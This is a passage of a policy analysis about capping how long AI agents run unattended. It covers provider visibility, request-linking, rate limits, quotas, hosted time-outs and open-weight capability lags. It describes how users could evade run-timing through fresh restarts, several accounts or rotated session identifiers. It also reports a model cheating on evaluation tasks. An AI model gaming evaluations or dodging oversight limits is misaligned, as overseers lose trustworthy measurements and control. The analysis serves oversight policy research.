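According to Anthropic, Claude Code also keeps a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's machine, for 30 days by default. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a compliance service for organisations that stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' machines for six years by default. An employer with this service could check how long its staff let agents work, even if no regulator could.

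Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, gives Anthropic a similar view of agents that customers design. Anthropic runs the scaffold and keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. *Scaling Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the session as separate from the model's context window, the text that the model can read at once. The full record can therefore survive when the scaffold trims that text, which removes one obstacle to counting actions.

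A session may still cover only part of a run. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely across many sessions and decide for themselves when to act. To cap such an agent, even a provider with every transcript would have to add up the sessions and find out when a person last looked at the work.

In May 2026 Anthropic let customers of the hosted service supply their own sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the agent's tools then run on the customer's infrastructure, while the agent loop stays with Anthropic. The company could still time the run and count tool requests, but it would know less about what each tool did on the customer's machines.

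An API that stores conversations lets a customer send only the new material, with a reference to what came before. The provider then knows which requests belong to one conversation without comparing them, but it doesn't know whether the next conversation continues the same job.

When requests are stateless, the customer's scaffold keeps track of the session and the provider receives separate requests. Under its standard terms, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, such as when it needs them to enforce its usage policy. Thirty days is long enough to look for most runs, provided the company can work out which requests belong to the same run.

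When a customer buys access through a cloud company, that company, rather than the model's developer, may hold even the pieces of a run. According to Anthropic, the cloud company processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud, while Anthropic processes it on Microsoft Foundry. A rule requiring "the provider" to time runs would need to define which company that is.

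Customers can add a zero data retention agreement to several of these arrangements. Anthropic then does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer, except in cases such as flagged content and legal holds. It does keep the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests for misuse. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* extends the agreement to Claude Code for qualifying enterprise customers.

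A provider that deletes the text could still time a run, as long as it keeps the times of requests and some way to tell runs apart. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, points out that a company can monitor activity as it happens without keeping logs. The agreement mostly prevents a provider from later comparing the contents of different requests.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models so that it can compare requests, including those from customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for instance when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. The requirement applies on every platform that offers these models, but on Amazon's and Google's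 platforms the retained data stays with the cloud company. Eligible organisations can instead have the safety data sent to their own storage.

This weakens the argument that customers' privacy agreements permanently prevent providers from seeing long runs, because a provider can make data retention a condition of using its best models. However, finding misuse is easier than timing runs. A provider can detect a pattern of attacks by looking at everything an account sends, but to enforce a cap, it must know which of those requests belong to one run and whether a person stepped in between them.

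Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic opened as a private beta in November 2026, moves the session history to the customer. The customer now operates the server, its database, and the workers where agents run their tools (Pogorelec, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, 2026). The model stays outside the customer's network. Customers can send model requests to Anthropic, a cloud company or their own gateway, and any zero data retention agreement applies as usual (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026).

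When the customer-run sandbox came out in May, The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* noted that companies could not run the whole service themselves, but six months later they could. Anthropic says some teams wanted this because their agents work unattended on company code and need access to internal systems. These customers were trying to protect their data, not to escape a cap, but this limits the provider's view just as much. Requiring providers to time every run would now conflict with a product Anthropic sells.

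### 2,400 requests from one key

A provider can't tell from a customer's daily request total alone whether an agent has run past a twelve-hour cap. For example, 2,400 requests in a day from one API key, the credential that identifies a customer's account, could come from a single agent that calls the model every 36 seconds for 24 hours. The same total could come from 240 customer-service chats of ten requests each, with a person typing every message. The cap should stop the agent but not the chats.

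A provider could often tell which requests belong to the same run by checking whether their histories overlap. Each request in an agent loop normally repeats the one before it, so a provider that finds one request at the beginning of another can infer that the second continues the first. It can do this without keeping the text by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the text changes.

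Part of the machinery for linking requests already exists, although Anthropic built it for another purpose. Providers save money through prompt caching, which avoids reprocessing the part of a request that repeats an earlier one. Anthropic holds the necessary hashes in memory until the cache entry expires. A related diagnostic feature briefly keeps a fingerprint of one request to compare with the next. Both features work under zero data retention.

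Grouping requests by overlapping text can merge separate chats or split one long run. The 240 chats probably all open with the same instructions and list of tools, so a program that counted this shared opening as overlap would merge them into one enormous run. The provider would have to ignore the opening and compare what follows. If an agent started afresh from its notes every 20 calls, its day would look like 120 separate chains of requests, each lasting twelve minutes, which would not look unusual next to 240 chats.

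The order and timing of the chains would help a provider tell the agent from a customer-service chatbot. The agent's chains follow one another around the clock, while chats with different customers overlap and usually become rarer at night. Tool results also look different from typed messages. But a help desk with customers in every time zone is busy at night too, and its chatbot may use tools to look up orders. Checking cache use adds little to comparing histories, and it fails if an agent waits so long for a test to finish that the cache entry expires.

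A session identifier declared by the customer would be simpler. The scaffold would attach the same random string to each request in a run, and the provider would start a clock when the string first appeared. The clock would be accurate for customers who follow the provider's definition of a run. But the scaffold's developer decides when to change the string, and may change it at every new conversation to make the logs easier to read.

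The provider would also need to know when a person had stepped in. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements of human involvement against internal data. When Claude decided that no human was involved in a tool call, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes detected a human where there was none. Under a cap, that mistake would restart the timer and let a long run continue. The opposite error occurs when a person reviews the agent's work outside the API and the provider mistakes a supervised run for an unattended one.

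Long runs are rare, so even a good detector can be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose there are 100,000 runs in a day and 100 of them exceed the cap. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest would also flag 999 runs that were within the cap. Only about one in twelve flagged runs would have exceeded it. That might be accurate enough for sending customers a message asking them to check on an agent, but not for cutting them off automatically.

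Some of these signals intrude on privacy much more than others. A random session identifier reveals little beyond how long a job lasted and how many calls it made. Hashes show which requests belong together without exposing their contents, though a record of someone's activity through the day may show when they work. Comparing the meaning of requests could link an agent's conversations before and after a fresh start, but the provider would have to analyse the customer's text. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) considers such comparisons invasive and suggests that they may be appropriate only in high-stakes domains.

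A customer determined to hide a long run could weaken any of these signals. If customers aren't trying to hide their long runs, a provider could probably recognise many of them from unbroken chains of requests and declared identifiers. The critics are right that this isn't a reliable way to time runs, but it shows providers more than the phrase "separate requests" suggests.

### Identifiers and activity logs

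*IDs for AI Systems* proposes a more general way to link an agent's activities. Each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session, would have its own ID. The ID would contain a unique string and could include or link to other information, such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that the current instance created or was created by.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent running a phone scam creates several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies. A telephone service receives each sub-agent's ID and records it with the call. After victims complain, investigators use the links between the IDs to trace the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user.

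An autonomy cap would depend more on links between instance IDs than on the IDs themselves, because the paper's working definition ties an instance to one context window and leaves memory aside. A job spread over 20 conversations would therefore have 20 IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest that a conversation should keep its ID when the user reloads it, and that a new branch should link to its ancestor. They acknowledge that companies may not notice every new instance, for example when a user's own software combines the outputs of two models. The paper leaves the details of IDs for agents that people run themselves to future work.

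*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the numbers an operating system gives running programs, which let it monitor each program and restrict the resources it uses. A time limit would be a natural addition to those restrictions. But the comparison is imperfect, because an operating system starts every program on its machine and can stop any of them, and no single company has that control over an agent that uses several services.

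Activity logs could record the length of a run directly. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that logs might include an agent's running time, its use of external memory and the computation it has used so far. One use they mention is limiting the lifetimes of certain agents, which is close to an autonomy cap. They also anticipated the difficulty with notes files, since a user might start another agent for the same purpose with the same inputs and memory. Investigators may therefore need to combine the logs of agents that continue each other's work.

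Such detailed records can reduce users' privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that as people hand more of their activities to agents, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. They suggest matching the amount of data collected to the risk of the activity. Under that approach, an agent that trades securities might have to log its running time in detail, while one that sorts holiday photographs would not.

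Developers have adopted little of this so far. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of 30 prominent agent products published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. One product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically so that websites could confirm their origin. Such a signature identifies the product but doesn't show how long the agent has been working.

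According to *AI Identity*, no technical standard covers a delegated task from start to finish. A cap on agents that pass work to each other would need something like such a standard, because otherwise each company involved could time only its own part of the task.

Logging is more developed. Ten of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined gave users detailed records of the agent's actions. Claude Managed Agents logs every tool call and its result, and Pogorelec reports that customers can export the log to their existing monitoring tools. In the self-hosted version, a company's security team could use this log to time every run on the company's servers, but Anthropic would need the company's cooperation to see those times.

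*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that when agents delegate work or operate across several organisations, whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, should oversee the whole chain. The provider runs this layer in a hosted agent service, but the customer runs it when a private scaffold calls an API. In that case, the customer has the complete history and can time the run directly.

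## What API providers can limit

Even if an API provider cannot time a run, it can refuse requests. The agent then can't continue unless its scaffold switches to another model. Providers already refuse requests for several reasons, and some of these refusals end long runs by accident. To work as an autonomy cap, though, a limit on requests must also keep the agent stopped until a person steps in.

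| Limit | What it caps | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Speed of an account's calls | Automatically, after a short wait |
| Tokens per day or week | Amount of text the model processes | Automatically, when the quota resets |
| Spending | Total cost | Someone adds money, or the account tops itself up |
| Session time-out in a hosted service | Length of one session | A person or a program starts another session |
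| Terms on scaffolds | Which software may connect | The customer changes software or payment plan |
| Account closure | All of a customer's access | The customer appeals or opens another account |

### Rate limits, quotas and budgets

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can send per minute. In late 2025, customers on the lowest paid API tier could send 50 requests a minute to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, or 500 a minute to OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent in the ten-hour database job calls its model once every 90 seconds, so even under the lower limit, one account could run 75 such agents at once for the full ten hours.

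A tighter rate limit can make runs longer. If the provider allowed only one request every three minutes, the 400 calls in the database job would take 20 hours instead of ten. Rate limits do restrict large groups of agents, since 1,000 agents working at the original pace would need 667 requests a minute. They also give people more time to notice a mistake before an agent repeats it.

A token quota limits how much work an agent can do, which is only loosely related to how long it runs. Suppose an account may use 10 million tokens a day. An agent that uses 5,000 tokens a minute needs only 7.2 million a day, so it can run continuously without reaching the quota. An agent that uses 100,000 a minute stops after 100 minutes. When the quota resets the next day, its scaffold can resume even if no one has reviewed the work.

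How much of a quota a job uses also depends on how often the scaffold starts a new conversation, because each stateless request resends the conversation's history. If each pass adds 5,000 tokens, a conversation of n calls sends about 5,000 × n(n+1)/2 input tokens. Ignoring the notes file, the database job sends 201 million tokens as two conversations of 200 calls, but only 21 million as 20 conversations of 20 calls. A quota of 50 million tokens a day would stop the job after about three and a half hours if the scaffold kept the long history, but would let it finish if the scaffold started afresh every half-hour. Frequent fresh starts therefore help a long run stay within a quota, as well as making it harder for the provider to recognise. The difference is smaller if the provider doesn't count repeated text.

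A spending limit comes closer to an autonomy cap, because a person normally has to add money once the budget is spent. At the April 2026 price of $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the input for the database job would cost $603 with long histories and $63 with short ones, before any discount for repeated text. A $50 budget would interrupt the job in either case. But a customer who wants an agent to work all weekend can deposit enough on Friday, or let the account top itself up automatically.

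Customers could also spread an agent's requests over several accounts. OpenAI's terms of use bar users from circumventing rate limits, which gives the company grounds to close those accounts. But it must first discover that they belong to the same person.

### Time-outs in hosted services

A provider that runs the scaffold as well as the model can stop the loop itself. Anthropic advertises that *Claude Managed Agents* sessions can work autonomously for hours, and charges $0.08 per session-hour of active running time plus the usual charge for tokens. It must therefore already measure running time. To enforce a four-hour cap, it would have to compare that time with the limit and restart the count whenever a person stepped in.

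It is harder for a provider to tell whether a person is involved. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says customers can send a running agent new messages to guide it or change its direction. Each message could reset the time limit, but a customer's program could send one every three hours. A stricter service might ask someone to log in and approve the next stretch of work, but that person could approve it without reading anything.

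Anthropic has built the service mainly for customers who don't want such interruptions. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* warns that an agent set up from the quickstart guide has all eight built-in tools, unrestricted outbound internet access and permission to act without human confirmation. Adding a default time-out would be a modest change to these settings but, like a scaffold's default, it would mainly stop agents that their users have forgotten about.

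In the self-hosted version, the customer runs the agent loop, but Anthropic still has one way to limit a session. Vonk (2026) reports in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that when a customer uses the Claude API, every model call carries identifiers for the session, the agent and its environment. These identifiers encode when the customer's server created them, and no setting turns them off. Anthropic could therefore refuse calls from any session more than four hours old, without reading the calls' text.

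Such a limit would run on Anthropic's servers, where the customer couldn't change it, but the agent could avoid it by continuing in a new session. Calls sent through other providers, such as Amazon Bedrock, don't carry the identifiers.

Providers can also send a request to a different model instead of refusing it. Vonk notes that, by default, if a safety classifier declines a request from the self-hosted service, a different and possibly less capable Claude model may answer it. Customers can turn this off. Switching models during long runs would be a poor substitute for a cap, because the agent would keep working unsupervised with a model more likely to make mistakes.

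### The OpenClaw cut-off

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its Claude subscriptions and began extending the restriction to other companies' scaffolds. This is the clearest example so far of a provider acting against a whole class of scaffolds.

Claude subscribers paid a flat monthly fee of up to $200. They could log in to OpenClaw with their Claude accounts and run agents for as long as they liked at no extra cost. Anthropic had already added weekly limits to its subscriptions in August 2025, after some customers kept Claude Code running continuously in the background. It then restricted the use of subscription logins in third-party agents from 18 February 2026 and urged people to use API keys instead, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*.

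The cut-off came on 4 April, with about a day's public notice, though The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* gives the date as 5 April. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and the investor Dave Morin had tried to negotiate but got only a one-week delay.

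Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the reason was capacity, because demand for Claude was growing and the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web reported that one OpenClaw agent working for a full day could cost $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, and cited an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw. The cost figures must describe extreme users, because 135,000 agents at $1,000 a day would cost $135 million daily. But one day of such use would have cost several times a subscriber's monthly fee.

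Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw with Claude if they paid for the extra usage or supplied an API key. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, offered discounts of up to 30 per cent on prepaid usage, and refunded those who asked. Some people said their costs would rise 10 to 50 times. Claude Code remained part of the subscription.

The case shows that a provider can quickly impose new conditions on a popular scaffold, even over its creator's objections. Subscribers could still log in to OpenClaw with the same account and pay for it separately, so Anthropic had to distinguish OpenClaw's requests from those of its own products. This suggests that providers can tell at least some scaffolds apart. It does not show how well Anthropic could recognise a scaffold that disguised itself as Claude Code, or a private one it had never seen.

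The case is much weaker evidence about autonomy caps. Anthropic wasn't trying to make agents safer, and it set no limit on how long they could run. Someone willing to pay API prices could keep the same agent working for a week. According to The Decoder, Cherny also contributed changes to OpenClaw that made better use of cached text, which would lower costs for people who moved to the API. A company trying to discourage long runs would be unlikely to help make them cheaper.

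Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out the open-source competition. Capacity and competition could both have played a part, and the exemption for Claude Code fits either explanation.

Metered pricing probably ended some long runs. Under a flat fee, another hour of work cost subscribers nothing extra until they reached a usage limit, so they had little reason to stop an agent that was achieving nothing. Paying by usage gave them a reason to check. But this affects cheap, low-value runs most, since an agent doing lucrative work can easily bring in enough money to cover its tokens.

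### Eight hours to act

A provider can also impose duties by contract. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) discusses a condition that the technology news site The New Stack reported in November 2026. According to the site's headline, customers who host the service themselves have "8 hours to act if it flags a safety risk in the software".

As reported, the condition sets a deadline for responding to a warning. Owen points out that the headline leaves open who issues the warning, what counts as a safety risk, whether acting means installing an update or shutting agents down, and what happens to a customer who misses the deadline. The phrase "in the software" suggests a flaw in the program Anthropic supplies more than concern about one agent's behavior.

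Anthropic's published rules do little to settle these questions. Its *Service Specific Terms*, as they stood five days before the beta opened, contain no eight-hour deadline. They allow the company to set additional terms for restricted-access programmes, so the deadline may be in an agreement specific to the beta. Neither Vonk nor KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) mentions the deadline, though both draw on the documentation.

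On any of these readings, the condition is not an autonomy cap. An agent could work unsupervised for a month without triggering a warning. After a warning, an agent calling its model every 90 seconds could make another 320 calls before the eight hours were up.

The condition is still a useful example of how a provider might govern agents it cannot stop directly. KIberblick reports that Anthropic has no remote access to a customer's server or logs, and that customers take over installing updates and spotting unusual use. Anthropic therefore has to rely on customers to act. It at least knows who they are, because it offers the beta only through its account teams.

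A provider could write an autonomy cap into the same sort of contract. The customer might agree to have a named employee review every agent's work at least once every 12 hours, to keep the service's activity logs, and to show them to an auditor. A customer that broke the agreement could lose access to the models, or have to explain the missing reviews after an accident.

Such a contract would do less to restrain an individual with an ordinary API key, because the provider would have little reason to audit them. That person could accept the terms, ignore them and face no consequences unless something went visibly wrong.

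### What a cap would cost a provider

A provider that charges by use earns more from longer runs, mainly because the agent processes more tokens. At the prices above, the database job with short histories would earn Anthropic $63 for input tokens and 80 cents for ten hours of hosted running time.

A cap might not lose the provider all of that revenue. If the job started at 6 p.m. under a four-hour cap, it would pause at 10 p.m. If someone approved the next stretch at 8 a.m. and another at noon, the job would finish at 2 p.m. The provider would sell the same number of tokens, but the customer would get the result ten hours later than without a cap. The provider would lose revenue when customers find the delay unacceptable, or when they review the first four hours and decide the job isn't worth finishing.

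A provider's commercial reason to restrict an agent depends more on the billing method than on the length of the run. Under a flat fee, a subscriber who runs an agent round the clock costs the provider money, which explains why Anthropic limited such use in 2025 and 2026. Under metered billing, the provider earns revenue from the same use. The industry has been moving towards metering. connorrandazzo, in *Anthropic Announces Managed Agents*, wrote that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot would switch to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026, and that Anthropic would move scripted use of Claude Code to a separate metered credit on 15 June. As flat fees disappear, providers lose a commercial reason to restrict long runs.

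Providers have other reasons to want limits. An agent that destroys a customer's data can damage the provider's reputation and bring lawsuits, and long runs compete for scarce computing capacity. But a provider that acts alone on these concerns may lose customers to its rivals. OpenClaw already worked with models from several companies when Anthropic changed its terms, and The Decoder reports that an OpenAI employee promptly hinted that his company would pick up where Anthropic had left off. According to the same article, Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic because it had the strongest models, so customers might stay anyway.

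Defenders of caps can reply that a common rule would remove most of the revenue loss a provider faces when it introduces a cap alone. Suppose two providers each earn $100 million a year from long runs. If only one introduces a cap, it loses 40 per cent of that revenue to the other. If both do, each loses 10 per cent to models outside the rule. The table gives one provider's revenue in millions of dollars.

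| | Rival has no cap | Rival has a cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider has no cap** | 100 | 140 |
| **Provider has a cap** | 60 | 90 |

Each provider earns more without a cap, whatever its rival does. Suppose each values the reduced risk of accidents from its own cap at $20 million a year. Neither would introduce a cap alone, because it would cost $40 million, but both would gain from a rule that cost each of them $10 million. On these invented figures, the absence of caps today is little evidence of whether providers would support a common one.

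The table also shows why a voluntary agreement might not last. A provider that quietly dropped its cap while its rival kept to the agreement would earn $50 million more, well above the $20 million it valued the cap at. Someone would therefore have to check compliance and punish violations. A cap on hosted agents would be fairly easy to check, because an inspector could open an ordinary account, start an agent and see whether it stopped on time. A cap on the public API would be harder to check, since the result would depend on how the inspector's scaffold arranged its requests.

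Competing companies that agree to restrict what they sell may also break competition law, so providers might prefer a regulator to set the limit. A regulator could apply the same definition of a run to everyone and cover the cloud companies that resell the models. How much business would still go elsewhere depends on the alternatives, above all on whether an open-weight model could finish the same job.

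## How long open-weight models can work unattended

A scaffold can keep even a weak open-weight model running for as long as its owner likes, but switching to such a model helps only if it can finish the task. The third step in the case against caps therefore depends on how long a task open-weight models can complete unaided, and how far they trail the models that providers keep on their own servers.

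### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research group that tests how well AI agents work on their own, uses the time horizon to measure this. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

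p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

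A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with an eight-hour horizon might take two hours to finish a task that takes a person eight, well within a four-hour cap.

Running time can also be much longer than the horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share them. An agent working through them one by one could run for days without needing a horizon of more than an hour. Many long runs probably consist of short, separate tasks like these, such as translating a backlog of documents or making the same change in thousands of files. For such work, a user may lose little by switching to a weaker model.

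Unattended work usually needs a success rate above 50 per cent. METR also reports 80 per cent horizons, which are much shorter. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 31 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of less than four minutes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February 2026, reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

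### From half an hour to a 20-hour attack

In June 2025 METR published time horizons for six open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a horizon of five minutes. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had the longest, at 31 minutes, close to the 39 minutes OpenAI's o1 had reached in December 2024. But OpenAI's o3, released six weeks before R1-0528, had a horizon of 92 minutes, about three times as long. METR spent only about one working day per model trying to get the best performance from each, so a better scaffold might have narrowed the difference.

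Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, reached a time horizon of roughly an hour in November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 54 minutes. METR's log of new measurements lists no other open-weight model between November 2025 and May 2026.

By then METR was also having difficulty measuring the strongest closed models. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving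 rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to unusual machine-learning problems, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure. A horizon measured on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to a model's horizon on other tasks.

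Tests on individual long tasks are more informative for current open-weight models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, then Moonshot AI's newest model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

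An open-weight model completed a 20-hour task without help in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

A user can also make up for low reliability by trying again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models. This works when failures are harmless and success is easy to recognise, so it would work much less well for converting a live database.

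### Two months behind or eight

Most evaluators express the difference between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open one. Their estimates vary widely, even for the same model.

CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as a closed model from December 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested both models on short cyber tasks and longer simulated attacks. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and found much smaller lags. The table gives all the estimates in months.

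| Model | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Overall ability (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | 5 | At least 7 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 4 | Just under 7 | 6 |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, but can't easily train for tests they have never seen. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored it at 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. PortBench is also closer to the work people leave an agent to do overnight.

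However, private tests don't always show a large gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from thousands of input files. Kimi K3 met 51 per cent of the grading criteria, second only to Claude Fable 5, which met 56 per cent.

Poor hosting can make an open-weight model look less capable than it is. A company that serves the model may configure it badly or compress it too much without the evaluator noticing. METR has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps none of METR's private tasks. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights, running them on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores, so poor hosting can't explain the lags it found.

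The scaffold and the amount of computation also matter. Skeptiklog (2026) lists GLM-5.1 at 63.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and at 66.5 when it ran inside Claude Code. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and limited each PortBench attempt to a million tokens, weighted by type. This makes the comparison fair, but the results show little about what a model could do with a better scaffold and a weekend to work. Developers often allow more computation. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi notes that Moonshot AI ran the model at maximum effort for its published scores, and estimates that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and more likely six.

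Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October, was closer, scoring 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Artificial Analysis revises the tests in the index, which may account for some of the wider gap.

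*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different Artificial Analysis index, with a constant scale, to compare models over a longer period. When Moonshot AI released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the first closed model to reach its score was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags count from the public release of the closed models, which their developers may have had privately for some time before.

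On Epoch AI's own index, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. Six months seems a reasonable working estimate for long unattended jobs. This is longer than the averages based mostly on public tests and close to the lag UK AISI found for long attacks, though those attacks cover only one kind of work.

### Developers' demonstrations and outside tests

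Developers advertise longer runs than outsiders have usually tested. Skeptiklog repeats a claim that GLM-5.1 can work on a single task for eight hours, whereas earlier models ran out of new approaches and stopped making progress however much time they had. Moonshot AI's walking simulator was also the company's own demonstration, and Moonshot reports the number of missions and reviews instead of hours.

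A demonstration of this kind shows that a long run can succeed, but not how many other attempts failed, how much the developer prepared the task, or whether anyone stepped in. Moonshot AI also reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent on an internal test of long coding jobs, up from 55.95 per cent for Kimi K3. Because the company designed the test and ran it on its own models, the improvement is more informative than the scores themselves.

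Outside tests give some support to these claims. In Artificial Analysis's office-work test, Kimi K3 ran for nearly an hour on each task. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. Together with the 20-hour network attack, these results make useful runs of several hours plausible, but they don't establish that an open-weight model can be trusted with an arbitrary job for that long.

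### How long a cap would withhold an ability

Suppose only closed providers apply a cap, and open-weight models trail closed ones by L months. If horizons double every D months, the best open-weight horizon is 2^(−L/D) times the best closed one. With a doubling time of 4.3 months and a lag of six months, that is 2^(−6/4.3), or about 38 per cent.

A doubling time of 4.3 months is a reasonable assumption for recent progress. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons on METR's tasks now grow about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months on its own tasks. METR's older estimate of seven months would raise the open-weight share to 55 per cent at the same lag.

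The table assumes the best closed model has a 20-hour horizon and shows how the result changes with the lag. The last column uses METR's curve with β = 0.65, the value implied by the two horizons of DeepSeek's R1-0528.

| Lag | Share of the closed horizon | Open-weight horizon | Chance of finishing a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 hours | 50% |
| 3 months | 62% | 12.3 hours | 42% |
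| 6 months | 38% | 7.6 hours | 35% |
| 12 months | 14% | 2.9 hours | 22% |

A model with a much shorter horizon can still complete some long tasks. An open-weight model that lags six months behind the closed one finishes a 20-hour task about a third of the time. The gap between them is smaller on a one-hour task, which the open-weight model finishes 79 per cent of the time and the closed model 88 per cent.

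Open-weight models will be able to do a job about six months after closed models can, though the lag could be as short as three months or as long as twelve. A cap that only closed providers obey therefore delays determined users' access to an ability by that long but doesn't prevent it. The delay is useful if people spend it preparing, for instance by fixing the software flaws that capable agents could exploit.

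The delay also depends on when developers release new weights. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot AI released them on its target date of 27 July and no other open-weight model overtook Kimi K3 before 4 November, users of open weights had by then waited about 194 days for abilities slightly beyond Kimi K3's. They waited only 64 days for abilities that K3.1 Pro just matched. The lag on release day is therefore the shortest delay, and the average delay is longer.

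When progress speeds up, the same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability. thezvi makes this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier open-weight models, but at a time when more was happening each month.

### The longest tasks

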